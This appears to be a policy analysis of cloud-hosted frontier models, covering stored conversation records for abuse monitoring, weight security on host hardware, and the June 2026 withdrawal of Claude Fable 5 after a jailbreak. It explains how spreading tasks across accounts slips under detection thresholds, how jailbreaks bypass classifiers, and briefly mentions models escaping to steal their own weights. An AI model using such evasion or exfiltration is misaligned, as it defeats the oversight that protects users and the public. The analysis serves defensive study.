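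Customer-held records can also recreate the four-platform problem within a single cloud. Suppose a thief steals keys from four companies and sends 10 suspicious tasks through each. If the detector examines each company's records separately, it counts only 10 tasks per company and never reaches the alert threshold of 15. Anthropic promises monitoring across accounts, but has not explained whether that includes accounts belonging to different customers. OpenAI could in principle add up signals from many customers, but only if its systems send a signal before any single customer's total is high enough to cause an alert.

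The best argument for the arrangement customers disliked most, in which Anthropic would have received Fable traffic from Bedrock, is that Anthropic could have counted tasks on both Bedrock and its own service. AWS and Anthropic can now each compare accounts only on their own service. AWS could restore part of what was lost by sending Anthropic a category and a count without any conversation text, which would intrude much less on privacy. The two companies would still need a lawful way to recognise the same user on both services.

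### The rules in late 2026

By late November 2026, AWS had replaced the June arrangement on Bedrock with a different required setting, `aws_review`, for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Under this setting, AWS keeps prompts and outputs inside its own boundary for up to 30 days and may have its staff review them, but does not share them with Anthropic. AWS still accepts the old `provider_data_share` setting from customers who had already chosen it, but calls it "legacy" and no longer sends any conversations to a lab because of it.

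AWS introduced the new setting with Fable 5.1 on 1 September, in a post that named Amazon personnel as the reviewers. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a service that tracks companies' terms, compares AWS's service terms of 21 August and 2 September and notes that AWS had removed the sentence about transferring content to Anthropic for abuse detection. ConductAtlas still tells readers that they must opt in for their content to go to Anthropic, which no longer matches AWS's documentation. AWS's statement that it does not share content "today" leaves open whether Anthropic received any Bedrock conversations during the summer, so companies that used Fable 5 in July have reason to ask.

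Some details still don't match:

- In its documentation on abuse detection, AWS limits possible human review to conversations that a classifier has flagged. In its documentation on data retention, it reserves the right to review any request to a Fable model.
- Anthropic requires platforms to keep Covered Model conversations for at least 30 days, whereas AWS keeps them for up to 30 days. Both can be true only if AWS deletes them on the thirtieth day.
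- AWS's instructions for Mythos 5 tell customers to agree to share data with Anthropic, yet AWS says that it does not currently support sharing with any lab.

A retailer can probably accept these differences, but a law firm needs to know whether someone outside the firm might read an unflagged conversation about a client. The storage location also matters. If a customer lets Bedrock send requests to whichever Region has capacity, AWS stores the conversation in the Region that processed it, which may differ from the one where the customer set up its account.

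On other platforms, the company that runs the model usually keeps the records. Anthropic handles them on Claude Platform on AWS, while records for the version of Claude that Google operates stay in Google's cloud. On Microsoft Foundry, the retention rule applies to a whole Azure subscription, so a customer that wants to keep ZDR for older Claude models has to open a second subscription for the Covered models.

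For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged, again for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask it to keep nothing. A company whose conversations are almost all harmless will find this much easier to accept. But if neither of the two questions in Houze's example triggered a flag, AWS would have no record it could use to connect them.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's full replacement was available by late November. The *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* request form describes EFS as "rolling out to eligible customers in phases", but Anthropic's rules for Covered Models still put the rollout in the future, and AWS described customer-held keys and storage as plans. Some customers may have had early access. The status of OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is even less clear. OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical paper in September,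 but may not have done either.

For now, eligible organisations can use the Fable models with ZDR. AWS's version of this offer ends on 31 December 2026, after which AWS will store their conversations for up to 30 days, as it does for other customers. If EFS is not ready for a bank by then, the bank will have to choose between accepting the storage and ceasing to use the model, a choice it rejected in June.

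The temporary offer also weakens Anthropic's case that storage is essential. Stolen enterprise credentials are one of its main examples of misuse that is hard to detect without a record, and the exempt customers are large enterprises. If someone stole a key from one of them this autumn, AWS and Anthropic might have had no record to search. The risk may be tolerable for a few months, because banks watch their own systems closely and can keep their own logs. If so, Anthropic should explain why it is not tolerable for other well-run companies.

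### How strong is the case for storing conversations?

In principle the labs are right, because nobody can connect a suspicious request to one from last week if last week's has been deleted. Neither lab has published a detection rate, so it is hard to judge how much this matters in practice. It would help to know how many campaigns the monitoring caught, how many of those a classifier would have missed, and how often the monitoring wrongly flagged a customer.

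In September, Anthropic described two campaigns that used stolen keys, one lasting three weeks and the other a month. A 30-day record would hold all or nearly all of either, which modestly supports that length. But Anthropic caught both campaigns, and one designed to outlast the record would be less likely to be caught. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" without showing that 30 days is the right period, and that it has not disclosed the length of the rolling window in EFS. Keeping that length secret makes some sense because an attacker could use it to pace an attack, but it also prevents customers from judging what they gain from the storage.

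Some monitoring does not need stored conversations. The alarm set at 15 tasks could run on a classifier and a counter for each account, with the text deleted immediately. This would catch best-of-N jailbreaking quite well, because each attempt is suspicious and the attacker makes hundreds. It would do badly against misuse made up of innocent-looking steps, such as the dating-app fraud. A lab that discovered a new kind of attack also could not search old conversations for it, as Capital One searched its old logs. The labs' argument for storing text is therefore strongest for slow, disguised and previously unknown misuse, which is also where success is hardest to measure.

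Storing conversations also exposes them to theft and court orders. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR) because it had never kept their data. It is unclear whether a court could obtain records held on a customer's own servers in a lawsuit against the lab, and *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* found that neither lab had addressed this.

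Moving the review from Anthropic to AWS solved only part of the confidentiality problem. It probably helped the hospital that had a contract with AWS but not with Anthropic. It did much less for a law firm whose clients expect no outsider to read their files, since an AWS employee is an outsider too. It also did not address Farris's worry about the CLOUD Act, because Amazon and Anthropic are both American companies.

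Data protection law also distinguishes between who receives data and how long it is kept. When Anthropic was going to receive the conversations, European customers had to treat it as a sub-processor, an additional company handling personal data on their behalf. They had to amend contracts, update records and reconsider the legal basis for each use. Keeping the data within AWS removes most of that work. But European law also requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, so a customer that agrees to 30 days of storage may have to explain why 30 days are necessary. Without published detection rates, the customer has little evidence to cite beyond the lab's assurance.

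Neither lab has disclosed its specific criteria for unsafe activity or published an independent audit of its search's design. Detailed criteria would help attackers, which is a reason to withhold them from the public but not from an auditor working in confidence. An auditor could plant invented campaigns in the traffic of consenting customers, some spread over several accounts or weeks, and count how many the detector found with seven, 30 and 90 days of records. If 30 days of records worked little better than seven, the labs could delete most of what they now keep.

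## Protecting model weights on another company's hardware

A cloud service can't run a model without a working copy of its weights, so the lab has to put copies on machines that another company owns. If one is stolen, the lab can't cancel it as it could a stolen API key. The lab and the host therefore have to settle who holds the encryption keys to those copies. They also have to decide whether the lab only needs the host to keep thieves out or also needs protection from the host.

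### From the lab's storage to the accelerator

After training, the lab stores the weights in encrypted form, usually on rented cloud storage, and decides which employees and programs may use the decryption key. Those employees could copy the weights, and so could anyone who takes over one of their accounts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten controls against theft. A second employee must approve requests for access to the weights, only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to the systems that hold them, and administrators must verify their identity again every hour. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave, which slows theft because the weights run to several terabytes. Transferring two terabytes would take under half an hour at ten gigabits per second, but almost two days at a hundredth of that speed.

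To offer Claude on Bedrock, AWS copies the model and the software that runs it into a deployment account that Anthropic cannot enter. AWS's Bedrock team owns a separate account for each lab in each Region, so a break-in to one lab's account need not expose another lab's model. But several of Anthropic's controls do not protect this copy of the weights. Approved laptops and hourly logins, for example, restrict only Anthropic's staff, who already have no access to it. AWS presumably controls the keys at this stage, so the people who could copy the weights are AWS employees with enough authority over the account, or intruders who gain that authority.

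When a serving machine starts, it fetches the encrypted weights, obtains the key and decrypts them. The weights then pass through the machine's main memory into the memory of its accelerators, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. An ordinary accelerator computes on unencrypted numbers, so encryption in storage doesn't protect the weights once they are loaded. A large model is spread over many accelerators, so a thief who reached only one would get only part of it. Someone who controlled the software on all of them, or had enough time alone with the hardware, could in principle get all of it.

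Backups, failed drives and retired models can also leave behind copies of the weights that are no longer needed. If the host runs the service, it has to destroy these copies.

The arrangement changes when Anthropic operates the service on rented machines, as it does with Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic can keep control of the account and the keys until the weights reach the machine, but the cloud company still owns the building, the machine and the lowest layers of software. Who operates the service therefore greatly affects who could copy the weights by logging in, but has much less effect on who could copy them by opening the machine.

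### What zero operator access protects

In older cloud designs, an administrator with enough privileges could log in to the physical machine running a customer's virtual machine and look at the virtual machine's memory. AWS designed its Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its rented machines, without such a login. Staff maintain the machines by sending commands from a fixed set, none of which returns the customer's data. AWS calls this zero operator access. It protects data better than a rule against looking, because employees have no tool for breaking the rule.

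NCC Group, a British security firm, reviewed the design of AWS's Nitro System and published its conclusions in 2023. A commenter in the dispute described below quotes its finding of "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise these security claims". That is good evidence about the design, since NCC Group had the expertise to find an obvious back door. But AWS commissioned the review, and it covered the architecture, so it could not establish that every machine in every data centre matched the plans.

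A more basic limitation is that AWS's promise is about customers' data. If Anthropic rents the machine, the weights are a customer's data and the promise covers them. On Bedrock, however, AWS's own Bedrock team rents the machine. Nitro keeps data-centre technicians out of it, but does not by itself restrict the Bedrock team, whose account holds the weights.

AWS's newer serving system for Bedrock, Mantle, extends the idea to that team. It leaves out the usual tools for remote login and accepts only software that AWS has signed. This makes theft by one dishonest engineer much harder, but it is less useful against a decision by AWS itself, because AWS decides what to sign.

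### Releasing the key only to approved software

A lab can reduce its dependence on the host by withholding the key until the host's machine proves what it is running. Confidential computing and attestation, which OpenAI's Tetali proposed for searching customers' conversations, make this possible for weights too. In a version where the lab controls the key, the process would run roughly as follows:

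1. As the machine starts, a security component in the hardware measures each piece of software before it runs. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the software. The measurements should cover the firmware, the operating system and the program that serves the model.
2. The lab's key service sends the machine a random number. The hardware puts the number and the measurements into a report and signs it with a private key that is meant never to leave the chip. The random number proves that the report is new, so nobody can reuse one from an earlier, honest start.
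3. The key service checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificates, and compares the measurements with a list of software versions that the lab has approved.
4. If everything matches, the service releases the key to the weights, encrypted so that only the protected environment on that machine can open it. If anything differs, the host has only encrypted weights, which it cannot run.
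5. The protected environment decrypts the weights in memory that the rest of the machine, including the host's administrators, cannot read. The accelerators have to produce signed reports of their own, and the connection to them has to be encrypted as well.

The protection depends on who runs the key service and who approves the software. If AWS does both, the process guards against a rogue AWS technician but gives Anthropic little that it can check. If Anthropic does both, AWS cannot start a new copy of Claude without Anthropic's agreement. That would give Anthropic real control over the weights but make the service less reliable, since a fault in Anthropic's key service could stop AWS from restarting Claude after an outage. A hospital that chose Bedrock so that it would depend only on AWS would then depend on Anthropic as well.

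The signature also has to come from someone the lab trusts. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sign for their own chips, and a cloud host cannot easily forge their signatures. But AWS designs the Nitro hardware and signs its reports, so a lab that worried about AWS as a company, and not only about individual employees, would have to rely on AWS's own signature. Anthropic runs Claude on accelerators designed by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and it can't assume that a protection available on one exists on the others.

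Even a perfect attestation report identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved serving program has a flaw that lets an intruder read its memory, the measurements will still match and the key service will still release the key.

### What physical access still threatens

Someone who can open a machine may be able to read signals passing between its chips, or disturb the hardware while it runs. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to recover secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD servers, including keys for signing attestation reports. Losing a signing key is worse than losing the contents of a single machine, because whoever has the key can falsely attest that an unprotected machine is protected.

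Chip makers generally exclude physical attacks of this kind from their security guarantees. The remaining defences are locks, guards, cameras, tamper alarms and records of who handled which machine. These work well against a burglar or a bribed technician, but the host runs all of them.

### Did Anthropic promise to keep out its own hosts?

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) started a public argument about whether Anthropic was breaking its own rules. It appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site that Habryka runs. The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. For models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, the policy required stronger protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to be "highly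 protected" against most attempts to steal the weights, and the attackers it listed included "corporate espionage teams".

Habryka argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could each assemble a team capable of stealing Claude's weights. Because Claude was sold in so many regions, he thought its weights were in ordinary data centres belonging to all three companies. He argued that a senior executive who ordered a theft could get the team to the machines without the usual supervision, and that a competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights without much difficulty. He also doubted that Anthropic had its own access to the cameras, or to entry records that the host could not alter. He concluded that Anthropic was probably in breach of its security commitments, since its security could be no better than its hosts'.

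His evidence about Microsoft was the weakest. He inferred that Microsoft's data centres held the weights because Claude had become available on Foundry, but one form of Claude on Foundry runs on Anthropic's infrastructure, so its availability there does not prove that Microsoft has a copy. The inference is much safer for Amazon and Google, which run Claude themselves.

Habryka mainly wanted to know whether the policy meant what it appeared to mean. He did not call Anthropic's conduct reckless. He wasn't sure that good security at Anthropic was good for the world, since a lab that expects rivals to steal its weights has less reason to race.

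Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments and had made no exceptions for clouds. This rules out the possibility that Anthropic holds its hosts to a lower standard than its own systems. It does not answer Habryka's question, because a standard applied everywhere can still exclude theft by a host. Clinton said he could not discuss specific partnerships, which is understandable but leaves outsiders with only his word. In a follow-up that Habryka relayed, Clinton pointed to an amendment of 14 May 2025, which removed "sophisticated insiders" from the standard.

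### Who is an insider?

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, relied on the same amendment, which he said put theft by a host's executives out of scope. The policy classed insiders as sophisticated if they had standing access to "systems that process model weights" or could request temporary access, but it did not define "insider".

Habryka took "insider" to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. Karnofsky took it to mean anyone with authorised access, citing the definition used by the US agency CISA. That definition includes vendors and contractors, so his usage is normal in the security profession. But the policy listed "internal employees" among the attackers it covered, and it separately required Anthropic to document how models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. A reader of the whole document would more naturally see a host as a partner than as an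 insider.

Habryka reported that none of the 5 to 15 people he had asked shared Karnofsky's reading, and that Claude's and Gemini's answers didn't match it either. This is weak support, since he chose the people and wrote the questions. He said he was 75% confident that a neutral judge would agree with him.

His objection about numbers is better. If "insider" includes everyone at a host who can reach the machines, he estimated that the exception covers 2,000 to 3,000 people, while a reader would expect 50 to 100. Under that definition, Anthropic could also give unencrypted weights to the chief executive of a rival technology company, and if he misused them, the theft would fall outside the standard because he was an insider.

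Karnofsky answered that thousands of people at partner companies did not have authorised access to the weights. He had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with that authorisation, and did not know why the policy referred to access to "systems" instead. This narrower definition is sensible, but it undermines his first reply. Under it, an Amazon executive who can get into the building but has no permission to handle Claude's weights is not a sophisticated insider, so the exception does not apply and Anthropic has to be protected against him after all.

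| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | Is theft ordered by a host's executive covered by the promise? | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own staff with access to systems that process the weights | Yes | Anthropic must be able to withstand its hosts |
| Anyone, at any company, with access to those systems | No | The exception may cover thousands of people |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights themselves | Yes, unless the executive has that authorisation | The policy's wording refers to systems, not weights |

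By the end, Karnofsky accepted that the promise covered a host's employees who had physical access but no authorisation. He said his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but that he did not know every detail of how it had vetted its partners. The argument had moved from what the policy meant to whether the protection worked, and neither man could offer the public any evidence on the second question.

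Another participant in the discussion raised a problem that applies even if one trusts Amazon. Criminals often get in by taking over the account of someone who already has access. If the standard does not require strong defences against a large group of insiders, it is hard to see how Anthropic can be highly protected against an organised gang that hacks one of those insiders.

### Would a host steal, and could it?

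Karnofsky doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from partners or that executives would approve such a theft, at least until models became far more capable. In an exchange with Habryka on Twitter, the entrepreneur Max Hodak argued that the theft would probably be a felony, that executives could go to prison, and that the damage to Microsoft would exceed any possible gain.

Habryka agreed that an attempt was unlikely. He guessed a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6% chance that one of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared such an attempt to Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which the company committed despite the enormous consequences of being caught.

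He also offered a hypothetical calculation in which 30% of Microsoft's share value depended on having the best model, stealing the weights raised its chance of having that model by ten percentage points, and the chance of getting caught was 10%. The expected gain would be 3% of the company's value, so the theft would be profitable on average if getting caught cost less than 30% of that value. But executives facing prison would weigh more than the share price, and a host has other things to lose. Amazon, for example, would be stealing from a company that it partly owns and that is a very large customer of its cloud.

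Hodak and Karnofsky are probably right about motive, at least for 2025. But the policy's wording is still flawed, because it listed kinds of attacker without limiting the promise to those with a good reason to attack. If Anthropic was relying on contracts, reputation and criminal law to restrain its hosts, it could have said so. These are respectable safeguards that most companies renting servers depend on.

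Another commenter defended the hosts on technical grounds, citing AWS's Nitro System as an example of what any competent cloud company does. The commenter argued that standing next to a server does not give anyone access to the data on it. That is correct for a technician or an executive acting alone, and Habryka made the theft sound easier than it is when he said executives could more or less "walk up to" the machines. Habryka replied that skilled teams with unlimited access to the hardware have a long record of breaking into machines. The TEE.fail attack, published a month earlier, supports his point.

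AWS's design is also weak evidence about other companies. Two years earlier, the stolen signing key in the Storm-0558 breach had shown that a leading host can fail at a basic security task. Habryka's own evidence about the hosts was indirect, though. Anthropic had published a paper on what confidential inference requires, and he took this as a sign that its hosts did not yet meet those requirements. A lab might well publish such a paper because its hosts fall short, but it might also publish one to describe what it had already begun to build.

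### What Anthropic excludes now

Karnofsky said he would press for a clarification in the next version of the policy. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* kept the disputed definition almost word for word. Anthropic still aimed to protect weights against corporate espionage but excluded "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined by their access to systems. It still did not say whether "insider" covered a host's staff.

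The second such report, which covers February to July 2026, still excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel ways of breaking in, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic says that no frontier developer can currently keep these groups out. This admission is useful to customers and governments, who might otherwise take "ASL-3" to mean protection from everyone.

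Anthropic also expects the problem to get worse. Its models are improving faster than its defences, which attracts more capable thieves. Stricter customer checks and measures against distillation make stealing the weights comparatively more attractive. And as Anthropic adds computing capacity from companies whose security varies, attackers have more places to target.

When several hosts hold a lab's model weights, the lab gains most by improving or dropping the least secure host, because a thief needs only one copy. Suppose three hosts each have a 1% chance of losing the weights to theft in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them does is about 3%. If one host's chance is 5% instead, the total rises to nearly 7%. Most of that risk comes from the weakest host, and excellent security at the other two can't compensate for it. These figures are invented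 because nobody has published real ones.

By February, Anthropic was offering its best models through its own service and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also had versions for national security work on AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where it did not monitor how customers used them. Using several platforms brings Anthropic customers and badly needed capacity and gives buyers a choice, but the extra risk falls mostly on third parties.

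Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes changes the company began making in April, when it decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work. One danger Anthropic had in mind was that its own models could break out of its systems and steal their own weights. These changes substantially improve the systems Anthropic controls, but AWS would have to make equivalent changes where it runs Claude in an account Anthropic cannot enter.

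Outsiders have trouble judging the result. The August report lists the same ten controls as February's, but Anthropic removed its caveats about six of them from the public version and did not say which six. Withholding weaknesses from thieves is reasonable. Even without the caveats, several of the controls clearly rely on the host. For example, Anthropic uses the cloud companies' own policy tools to stop anyone from saving weights to unapproved storage. These tools work against an intruder or a careless employee, but the host built them and could presumably override them.

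### Where the companies' commitments fall on RAND's scale

RAND, an American research institute, published the usual scale for comparing such commitments in 2024. Each of its five security levels (SL) describes the attackers that a lab should be able to stop:

- SL1 stops amateurs.
- SL2 stops professionals who take opportunities as they arise.
- SL3 stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 stops routine operations by the most capable cyber organisations, such as leading states' intelligence agencies.
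- SL5 stops the operations to which the very best of those organisations give top priority.

Anthropic's ASL-3 comes close to RAND's SL3 in protecting against outside criminals. It falls short on insiders, because a key goal of SL3 is to reduce insider threats, such as those from company employees, while ASL-3 doesn't cover the insiders with the most useful access.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop frontier models, so each has its own framework. The table uses 2025 versions for every company except Anthropic. A buyer should look for newer ones, since these documents change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July.

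| Company and document | Commitment on weights | Level on RAND's scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | None stated for its own plan; roughly SL3, with gaps for insiders |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A "High" security standard for models with High capability; no further development of Critical models until it has defined a sufficient standard | None stated |
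| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Recommended security rises with the model's capabilities | SL2 for serious help with weapons or cyberattacks; SL3 or SL4 for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders | None stated; close to SL3 |
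| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework (February 2025) | Added security measures once a model passes a critical capability threshold | None stated |

Google's framework is the easiest to check because it uses security levels that an outside party defined. It is also the least demanding for dangerous biology, where it recommends SL2 while Anthropic aims higher. Microsoft promises protection against insiders without Anthropic's exception, but the promise is worded so generally that it would be hard to test.

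The hosts wrote these frameworks mainly for models they develop themselves. Amazon's applies to "frontier models developed by Amazon", so it commits Amazon to protecting the weights of its Nova models, but not those of Claude or GPT-6 Astra on the same cloud. Amazon may well guard all of them equally, and it has strong commercial reasons to. But neither Amazon's framework nor Anthropic's states what level of security AWS has promised for Claude's weights.

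Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the industry, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. For models that can automate AI research, it also recommends protection against malicious insiders at every level, including the lab's own chief executive. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting these recommendations alone, arguing that a careful lab that stopped to build such defences could fall behind careless ones. That argument has some force, but it also means that no lab has promised to follow the strictest rule about insiders.

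The policy partly answers Habryka. It suggests that companies subject to a credible, industry-wide safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all subject to such a regime, Anthropic would have a principled reason to exclude them from the threats it guards against. No such regime exists yet, so for now Anthropic is trusting its hosts without one.

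SL4 would be particularly hard to reach across several clouds. RAND advises labs to keep copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and to use confidential computing while the model runs. Selling through three hosts in many regions makes the first recommendation harder to follow, and the second depends on hardware that the hosts choose. RAND's scale also ranks attackers by their ability to break in from outside, but a host already controls the building and the machines and often holds the keys, so a lab could reach SL4 against a foreign intelligence agency and still be exposed to its host.

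An outside auditor could resolve much of this without helping a thief. For each cloud, the auditor would need to know how many copies of the weights exist, who can approve the software that runs them, and whether a machine can obtain the decryption key without attestation. The lab could then publish a RAND security level for each host and state separately whether that level includes protection from the host itself. If Bedrock reached SL3 and another platform only SL2, the lab could keep its most dangerous model off the weaker platform until it improved.

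## Handling incidents, jailbreak reports and withdrawal of a model

The companies that run a model can switch it off, though nobody can recall a stolen copy of its weights. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 from every platform three days after releasing it. Researchers at Amazon, one of the model's cloud hosts, had found a jailbreak (a way of prompting the model that got past its safeguards), and the US government had responded with an export control order. The shutdown took an evening, but customers waited more than two weeks for the model to return.

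### Who can do what when something goes wrong

Responding to an incident involves seven stages. Someone has to detect the problem, tell the other companies, judge how serious it is, contain it, repair the cause, restore the service and report what happened. The stages overlap, because a company may have to contain a problem before it understands it.

Who runs the model mainly determines which company can perform each stage. The table compares Bedrock, where AWS runs Claude, with two services that Anthropic runs on other companies' clouds. Most entries are inferences from who controls the software, because AWS's public incident terms don't go into this much detail.

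| Stage | Claude on Bedrock | Claude Platform on AWS, and Claude in Microsoft Foundry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | AWS from traffic, Anthropic from its own tests and outside reports, the customer from its logs | Anthropic from traffic, tests and reports, the customer from its logs |
| Tell the others | AWS and Anthropic each have to tell the other, and AWS tells customers | Anthropic tells the cloud company and customers |
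| Judge severity | Anthropic knows the model best, AWS knows which customers it affects | Anthropic |
| Contain | AWS can suspend accounts or the whole model, Anthropic has to ask | Anthropic can do both, and the cloud company can probably block logins |
| Repair | Anthropic writes the fix and AWS installs it | Anthropic |
| Restore | AWS, once Anthropic agrees | Anthropic, with the cloud company if it had blocked access |
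| Report | AWS and Anthropic | Mainly Anthropic |

Google's managed version of Claude works much like Bedrock, with Google in AWS's place. OpenAI's models on Azure also work much like this. Microsoft runs the model, and OpenAI would have to supply any change to it. With Gemini, Google can perform every stage itself except those that depend on the customer's logs.

Under AWS's published incident terms, AWS handles failures of Bedrock and customers handle incidents on their own side. This division works for an outage or a stolen password. AWS also refers customers to GuardDuty, a monitoring service that can detect, for example, someone logging in from a new location and removing the customer's Guardrails.

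A jailbreak of Fable falls under neither AWS's responsibilities nor the customer's. Bedrock is working as designed, and nobody has broken into the customer's account. The weakness is in Anthropic's model and classifiers, and the terms do not mention Anthropic. AWS and Anthropic may well have agreed in a private contract who handles jailbreaks. But if the garden retailer's engineers came across one, they could not learn from the public terms which company would fix it.

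### From Amazon's test to a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Amazon's researchers tested the safeguards and found a way to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. Up to that point, the response was going as it should, because the host had found a problem and told the company that could fix it.

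On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call scheduled for another purpose. They encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he spoke to Bessent the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

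There are conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. One official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Another told Politico that export controls "were a last resort after begging them for hours", according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. People close to Anthropic said the company was told in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, within 90 minutes, and was given no explanation of the threat. In Herrera and Nolan's account, the demand would have let Anthropic fix the jailbreak instead of taking the models down.

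These differences affect how to judge Anthropic's conduct. A company with a written report and several hours can reproduce the jailbreak and perhaps restrict the affected kind of request, whereas a company with 90 minutes and no details can do little except switch the model off or refuse to do so.

Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because the powers it cited were not designed for models that people reach only over the internet. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it complied by shutting both models off for everyone, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

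### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic considered Amazon's discovery minor. Anthropic said its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that anything dangerous has to get past a wide safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets into this margin but no further. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic placed the discovery in the margin because people who defend software routinely ask AI models to look for flaws in it.

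Anthropic supported this with tests. It found that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could check it.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had read the report and sided with Anthropic. She told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with what the researchers had found. She thought they had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a neutral referee, but few other outside critics of the order had read it. Nearly 80 security executives and experts argued more broadly in an open letter that Anthropic's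 models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that removing them hurt defenders while rivals were catching up.

The administration saw the report as proof of a national security risk. An official told Axios that other companies' models were less of a concern because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

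Amazon's judgement is the hardest to establish. Axios' sources said Amazon's report showed how to reach parts of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat. But according to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including other labs'. If so, an order against one lab's models was not the obvious response to what he had said.

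Anthropic probably had the stronger argument about what this jailbreak gave an attacker, but its answer to the government's underlying worry was weaker. Fable's safeguards keep the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities, so even a harmless bypass is a reason to check whether a similar trick would unlock something worse. Tests on Haiku can't settle that, because Haiku has no comparable abilities to unlock. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later provided better evidence. Its researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This suggests that a short, narrow restriction while CAISI ran its tests would have been enough.

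The jailbreak may also not have been the only reason for the order, which covered Mythos 5 even though that model lacks the classifiers Amazon had bypassed. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. The government might therefore respond differently to a similar jailbreak at a lab it trusted than it did in June 2026.

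### Amazon as host, investor and competitor

Amazon was selling Fable on its cloud and had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023. It also competes with Anthropic through its Nova models, and in October AWS (2026) announced Nova 2.5 Sonic and Claude Haiku 5.5 in the same weekly roundup. Amazon was also one of the first partners in Project Glasswing, which gave it another reason to test Anthropic's models. Under that project, Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos so they could fix their own software.

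The evidence doesn't establish a motive. The order took a competitor's best model off the market, but it also took a product away from Amazon's customers and threatened the value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic, which was preparing to list its shares. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether Jassy expected his remarks to lead to export controls. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. People familiar with the company gave a slightly different account, saying Jassy brought up the jailbreak himself.

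Amazon's roles as host and investor are a problem even if everyone acted in good faith. Some people will think a host that reports a serious weakness is acting out of self-interest, but it would be much worse for the host to keep quiet to protect its investment. A sensible rule would let the host go to the government at any time, but require it to send the lab the same written report at the same time, with its own estimate of severity and a statement of its financial interests. The lab could then answer the actual claim, and officials would know who was making it.

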